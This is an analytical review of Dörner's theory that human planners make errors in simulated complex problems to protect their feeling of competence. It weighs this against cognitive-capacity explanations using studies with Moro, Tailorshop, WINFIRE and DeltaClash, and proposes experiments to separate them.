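According to Dörner, planners make many of these errors because doing so makes them feel better. When participants see a simulated town slipping out of control, they begin to doubt that they can cope, and they act to remove the doubt instead of helping the town. They are protecting what Dörner calls the feeling of competence, which is a person's own estimate of their ability to cope and may be higher or lower than their actual ability.

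The argument has four steps:

1. People need to feel able to cope with their situation.
2. Failure in a complex task, or the prospect of it, lowers that feeling.
3. Some actions restore the feeling at once, whatever they do to the problem.
4. The errors in the catalogue are actions of this kind, and people commit them for the sake of the relief.

Planning requires some confidence because, as Schaub points out, people who have no faith in their own ability will not act at all. But people can also find easy ways to feel more capable without solving the original problem. Dörner and Güss give the example of someone who shouts at another person and gets a frightened silence in return. The shouter feels more capable because the shouting had an effect.

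The main difficulty is in the last step, showing that the planner ignored a result in order to avoid bad news. Few people would deny that ignoring it has that effect.

### Four errors as forms of relief

A planner who makes a ballistic decision never checks its effects and so never learns if it failed. According to Schaub, such a planner cares more about having done something than about solving the problem, and can go on believing "I can do this". This account only partly fits the team in Moro that never followed up its nutrition campaign. The campaign had worked, so checking the figures would have raised the team's confidence. Self-protection explains the omission only if the team feared that the campaign had failed.

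With methodism, planners don't have to admit that a situation is new. Some groups running the chocolate company relied on calculating profit margins, and Dörner and Güss suggest that doing the arithmetic made them feel good. People regard mathematics as a superior mental activity, and once a group had a formula, it no longer had to think about alternatives.

Horizontal flight offers easy successes. Schaub describes frustrated decision-makers who pick tasks by their chance of success rather than by importance or urgency. The mayor with the telephone boxes could finish a calculation and know it was right, which was not possible with youth unemployment.

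Goal inversion fits the explanation best. According to Schaub, it follows sudden, very bad results that the planner feels unable to correct. The participant who called the deaths in the tribe an improvement in the population structure recast a failure as a success without changing anything in the simulation. The other three errors also save time or effort, but this remark seems to have brought only relief, unless it was a joke.

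### The emergency reactions of 1983

In his 1983 lecture, Dörner gave the idea a mathematical form. He assumed that people attach to each of their intentions, such as ending the housing shortage, an estimate of how likely they are to succeed. He called this estimate *ef*, for effectiveness, and compared it to self-confidence. The relative frequency of what he called emergency reactions then depends on it:

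p = 1 − *ef*

A mayor who puts the chance of success at 0.8 has an emergency reaction on about two occasions in ten (p = 0.2). If setbacks reduce the estimate to 0.3, p rises to 0.7. Dörner also assumed that people tend to attack whatever is in their way while they still see a good chance of success, and increasingly flee or resign themselves as that chance shrinks. The attacks could be drastic. When factory output fell, some participants threatened to execute the workers for "sabotage", and others dismissed them en masse.

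In an emergency reaction, people also cut their thinking short. They take the first option that looks usable, stop coordinating their measures, fall back on familiar behaviour and no longer revise their beliefs. Dörner thought this made sense for someone facing a sabre-toothed tiger, but not when warnings of danger arrive by telex or on a screen.

The estimate *ef* also influences which problem a person works on. In the model, a person's intentions compete for control of action, and each becomes more pressing as its deadline approaches and less pressing when the person fails at it. If *ef* is high, the simulated person works through these intentions calmly. If it is low, they jump from one intention to another or get stuck in unimportant details. Dörner had seen both habits in unsuccessful mayors, and the model accounts for them with a single quantity, although they look contradictory.

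Dörner had no measurements to show that the relation between p and *ef* is a straight line, and he named no value at which attack changes to flight. He reported that his participants differed in self-confidence, but gave no figures. When he ran the model on a computer, its behaviour looked human to him, but he left it to later studies to test whether it could predict what people do.

The lecture also suggests why some people lose confidence sooner than others. Faced with something unfamiliar, a person can borrow a structure from something they know, for example by picturing the circulation of money as water flowing between containers. Someone who thinks of such comparisons easily always has something to try, so their *ef* stays fairly stable. Unsuccessful participants kept complaining that nothing occurred to them. In this version, a weakness in thinking causes the loss of confidence, which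 then makes the thinking worse.

### From one cause among four to the main cause

For some time, the protection of competence was only one of several proposed causes. Schaub lists four, based on a 1994 paper he wrote with Dörner. Two are cognitive: the limited capacity of conscious thought and the limited capacity of memory. The other two are motivational: the excessive weight people give to whatever they currently want, and the protection of their feeling of competence. On this view, many errors come from trying to save effort. Schaub quotes Dörner's 1989 book, which says that a planner who traces everything to one central variable avoids a great deal of analysis, and later saves time in gathering information and planning.

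In 2022, Dörner and Güss went much further and concluded that the main causes of the 24 errors are motivational and emotional, not cognitive limitations. They based this on PSI theory, Dörner's computational theory of how needs, emotions and thinking interact. The theory represents three needs as tanks, and a need gets stronger as the level in its tank falls.

| Tank | What fills it | What drains it |
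|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | a smile, approval, body contact | disapproval, an angry face |
| Certainty | a prediction that comes true | an unexpected event |
| Competence | success of any kind, even at something irrelevant | failure of any kind |

Disapproval and surprises also drain the competence tank, because they count as failures. A mayor whose forecast turns out wrong feels both less certain and less competent.

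When a person's sense of competence falls, arousal rises. The body prepares to act, with tenser muscles, sharper senses and a faster heart, and the person concentrates on whatever might restore it. Thinking becomes quick and coarse. Only the strongest associations come to mind, and the person overlooks side effects and long-term effects.

Arousal is therefore a second way for a low sense of competence to cause errors, which the four-step argument leaves out. Ignoring a bad result gives a planner relief, but forgetting the pasture because of agitation does not, and that error is only a by-product of the agitation. Evidence that stress makes people careless would support this part of the theory without showing that anyone makes errors in order to feel better.

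### Reading motives from behaviour

Dörner and Güss proposed a motive based on what participants did, usually with a "probably" or a "may", but did not measure how competent the participants felt. They acknowledge that researchers still have to define competence in measurable terms and test the theory. Until someone does, the reasoning can easily become circular. An observer could see an unchecked decision, conclude that the planner felt threatened, and then use the threat to explain the unchecked decision.

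Their summary table also lists more varied causes than their conclusion suggests. It lists competence as a cause, alone or with another need, for 16 of the 24 errors. It lists certainty, affiliation or both for another six. Time pressure is the only cause listed for the remaining two, inaccurate perception and acting without a plan. Dörner and Güss can still explain the certainty and affiliation errors through competence, since those tanks feed it. Time pressure is different because it can make people hasty however capable they feel.

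A more serious problem is that the theory explains opposite errors in much the same way. On this account, teams that plan too much gain an illusion of control, while teams that act without a plan escape a feeling of weakness. Groups that collect too much information feel that they are doing something important. Yet when another team saw no need to ask why its bitter chocolate was selling so well, Dörner and Güss took this as a display of competence too. If people can protect their sense of competence by gathering information or by declining to, neither behaviour can be evidence against the theory.

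A defender could reply that how competent planners feel determines which error they make. The 1983 model took this form, with attack at moderate confidence and flight at low confidence. The 2022 version is less clear, because a low sense of competence leads to caution and hesitation but also, through arousal, to quick decisions. Some other factor must determine which response occurs, plausibly time pressure. Planners who doubt themselves would then overplan when they have time and rush when they don't, while confident planners would do less of both. Researchers could test this by asking participants before each round how well they expect to cope, then comparing the answers with what they do next.

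Methodism would be an awkward case for such a test, because it begins with a success and the planner is presumably confident when the error occurs. According to Schaub, people don't examine their own methods after a failure because doing so would hurt, or after a success because it seems unnecessary. The second reason is complacency and involves no threat to the planner's sense of competence.

In *The Red Trousers*, a 2022 article on military and political folly, Dörner and Meck argue that people with unstable self-esteem look for signs of their own ability and overrate themselves once they find them. They also blame a lack of imagination, much as the 1983 lecture had. One of their examples is Joseph Joffre, the French commander-in-chief in August 1914. When General Lanrezac warned of strong German forces in Belgium, Joffre and his headquarters replied that this was impossible, that Lanrezac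 was exaggerating and that he was a coward.

Dörner and Meck defend their method as "theoretical consistency", which means showing that the behaviour is what one would expect from the theory. But the evidence that Joffre had unstable self-esteem consists largely of the conduct that this trait is supposed to explain. Joffre was also about to launch his own offensive, which he would have had to stop if Lanrezac was right. A confident general committed to his plan might have dismissed the warning too.

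### The rival account: too little knowledge and capacity

Dörner and Güss report that James Reason and Jens Rasmussen, whose work shaped the study of human error, attributed mistakes in unfamiliar situations mainly to a lack of knowledge or mental resources. This explains several of the errors well. A busy planner may forget a decision after passing it on. According to Reason's model, which Schaub summarises, people search their memory for a rule that worked in a similar situation before they take on the harder job of devising a new one. That would produce methodism even in someone who feels no threat. Familiar tasks also take less effort, which may be enough to explain horizontal flight. The account explains goal inversion less well, because calling a famine desirable doesn't reduce the mental effort required.

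Dörner and Güss consider a cognitive explanation for the WINFIRE player who fought one fire while two others spread. They think it unlikely that he overlooked the other two, since the fires were bright yellow and red on a dark green screen. But he could have noticed all three and still been unable to direct trucks and helicopters to all of them in time.

If limited capacity were the main cause, more intelligent people should do better. Dörner's early finding that intelligence made no difference therefore seemed to favour a different explanation. In his 1995 review, Funke describes several later studies that weaken this argument.

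Some studies used Tailorshop, a simulated shirt-making business. Putz-Osterloh and Lüer found in 1981 that intelligence was unrelated to success when participants could not see how the variables were connected, but correlated slightly with it when they were given a diagram. Funke then showed that intelligence mattered under both conditions when the sample covered a wider range of intelligence scores than students usually have. If nearly everyone in a study is bright, their differences in intelligence are too small to predict much.

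The measure of success can also hide a link between intelligence and performance. Süß, Oberauer and Kersting at first found no correlation between intelligence and the usual Tailorshop scores. They then noticed that all their participants were losing money on every shirt, so selling more shirts increased the loss. When they scored improvements in sales and profit margin separately and added the two scores, the total correlated significantly with the capacity to process information. They chose this score after finding no correlation with the usual ones, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

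Strohschneider's results are more relevant to the catalogue because he used Moro, one of the three microworlds in the 2022 paper. All seven scales of an intelligence test correlated significantly with how well participants ran the tribe. Limited capacity can therefore no longer be safely dismissed on the ground that intelligence does not matter.

However, these correlations do not refute the competence explanation. More intelligent participants may fail less often, keep their confidence and so have less need for relief from feeling incompetent. The competence and limited-capacity explanations both predict that these participants will do better, and both can be true if limited capacity causes the first failures and lost confidence causes the later ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change how people feel without changing the difficulty of the task.

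Two experiments in Funke's review come close to testing this explanation. In one, Hesse (1982) had people manage the same simulated epidemic, but told some that it was flu and others that it was smallpox. The smallpox group became more involved and took longer over their decisions. Because the simulation was identical, its difficulty cannot explain the difference. But people were slower with the more dangerous disease, which does not fit the simple idea that threat makes people hasty.

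Dörner and Pfeifer (1992) played loud noise to some participants while they fought five simulated fires. The noise did not affect their success or the number of errors they made, but it changed the kinds of errors. Stressed participants more often misjudged how strongly to intervene and tended to react to events instead of anticipating them. This is good evidence that stress changes how people go wrong, as the theory's account of arousal would suggest. But noise also distracts people, and it gives them no sign that they are failing, so the experiment provides little evidence about the protection of competence.

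Knowledge does not reliably prevent these errors either. In a simulation of a developing country, Reither compared development advisers with about ten years of experience to postgraduates just starting their first volunteer mission. The advisers were readier to make decisions and considered more kinds of action, but they stuck to standard strategies and did not adapt when conditions changed. Much of the simulated population starved under both groups. The advisers' reliance on standard strategies looks like methodism in people who knew the field well, though their knowledge may not have been useful in the simulation.

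### Studies of competence, self-reflection and training

Dörner and his colleagues have since tried to bring motives more directly into the study of complex problem solving. In *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving*, Güss, Burger and Dörner (2017) argue that researchers cannot study motivation, emotion and cognition separately. They illustrate this with a record of someone thinking aloud while working on a problem. Such a record can reveal doubts that a list of decisions would miss, but this one is an illustration in an opinion article and does not test whether the doubts caused the errors.

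The most detailed attempt to observe people regulating their sense of competence is Meck's dissertation, *Komplexitätsmanagement als Kompetenzmanagement* (2013), for which Dörner was first examiner. Meck built a simulation called DeltaClash, in which a group of farmers and a group of gold miners share one economy and environment. She ran it five times with people who worked in fields such as policing and industry. Each run had two groups of four to six players and covered 18 simulated years in three hours. Meck watched two people per run and coded their behaviour using categories she had defined beforehand.

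She describes six tendencies that protect competence:

- interpreting information imprecisely
- planning superficially
- acting outwardly instead of thinking
- screening out signs of failure
- retreating into a safe area
- seeking conformity with the group

None of the ten people showed all six, and each had a particular combination. Some combinations recurred, and Meck used these to derive seven types, including "the buddy" and "the drawing-board acrobat".

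Meck's study suggests that people have personal styles of error, which a theory based only on the level of competence would not predict. But seven types are a lot for ten people, and a larger sample might produce more types or make these seven less distinct. Meck did the coding herself, with the theory in mind, and her categories already describe the behaviour as serving competence. A second observer who did not know the theory could show whether others would interpret the behaviour the same way.

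Dörner and Güss cite a 2010 questionnaire study by van Doorn, Lang and Weijters, which found that people's reports of their everyday mistakes overlapped with how they rated their own worth and functioning. This links errors to something like the feeling of competence, but the link could run either way. Frequent mistakes give people reason to think less of themselves, and a low opinion of themselves may also lead them to remember more of their mistakes.

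Training studies make cause and effect easier to separate because they change what people do. Donovan, Güss and Naslund (2015) trained participants to reflect on their own thinking during a dynamic task. According to Dörner and Güss, these participants made fewer errors and performed better than a control group. Self-reflection therefore seems to help performance, but it remains unclear whether the errors come from a motive to protect one's sense of competence. Reflection may have made participants aware that they were avoiding bad news, or it may have reminded them to check results they had forgotten. If reflection threatens people who are already failing, we might have expected some of them to resist it.

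Hermida and Güss's error training improved performance in both CHOCO FINE and WINFIRE. This fits the view that people go wrong partly because they don't know what to look out for. It also fits the competence explanation, since participants who had just learned about common errors may have felt better prepared.

Dörner and Güss warn that lists of errors can mislead. They would rather teach people to ask "Why am I doing this?" and to be wary when the main purpose of an action is to protect their sense of competence. A researcher could compare this advice with an equally long reminder to check results and side effects. If the advice reduced ballistic decisions more than the reminder did, that would favour the competence explanation.

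A more direct test would manipulate people's sense of competence. Participants could all run the same town for an hour and then be told, at random, that they had done better or worse than most others. The feedback would not make the town harder to run, and random assignment would make the two groups equally able on average. If those told they had done worse then checked fewer of their results and spent more time on minor, manageable tasks, limited capacity alone would not explain the difference. The researcher would still need to ask participants how competent they felt and check whether their confidence recovered after they turned to the easier work.
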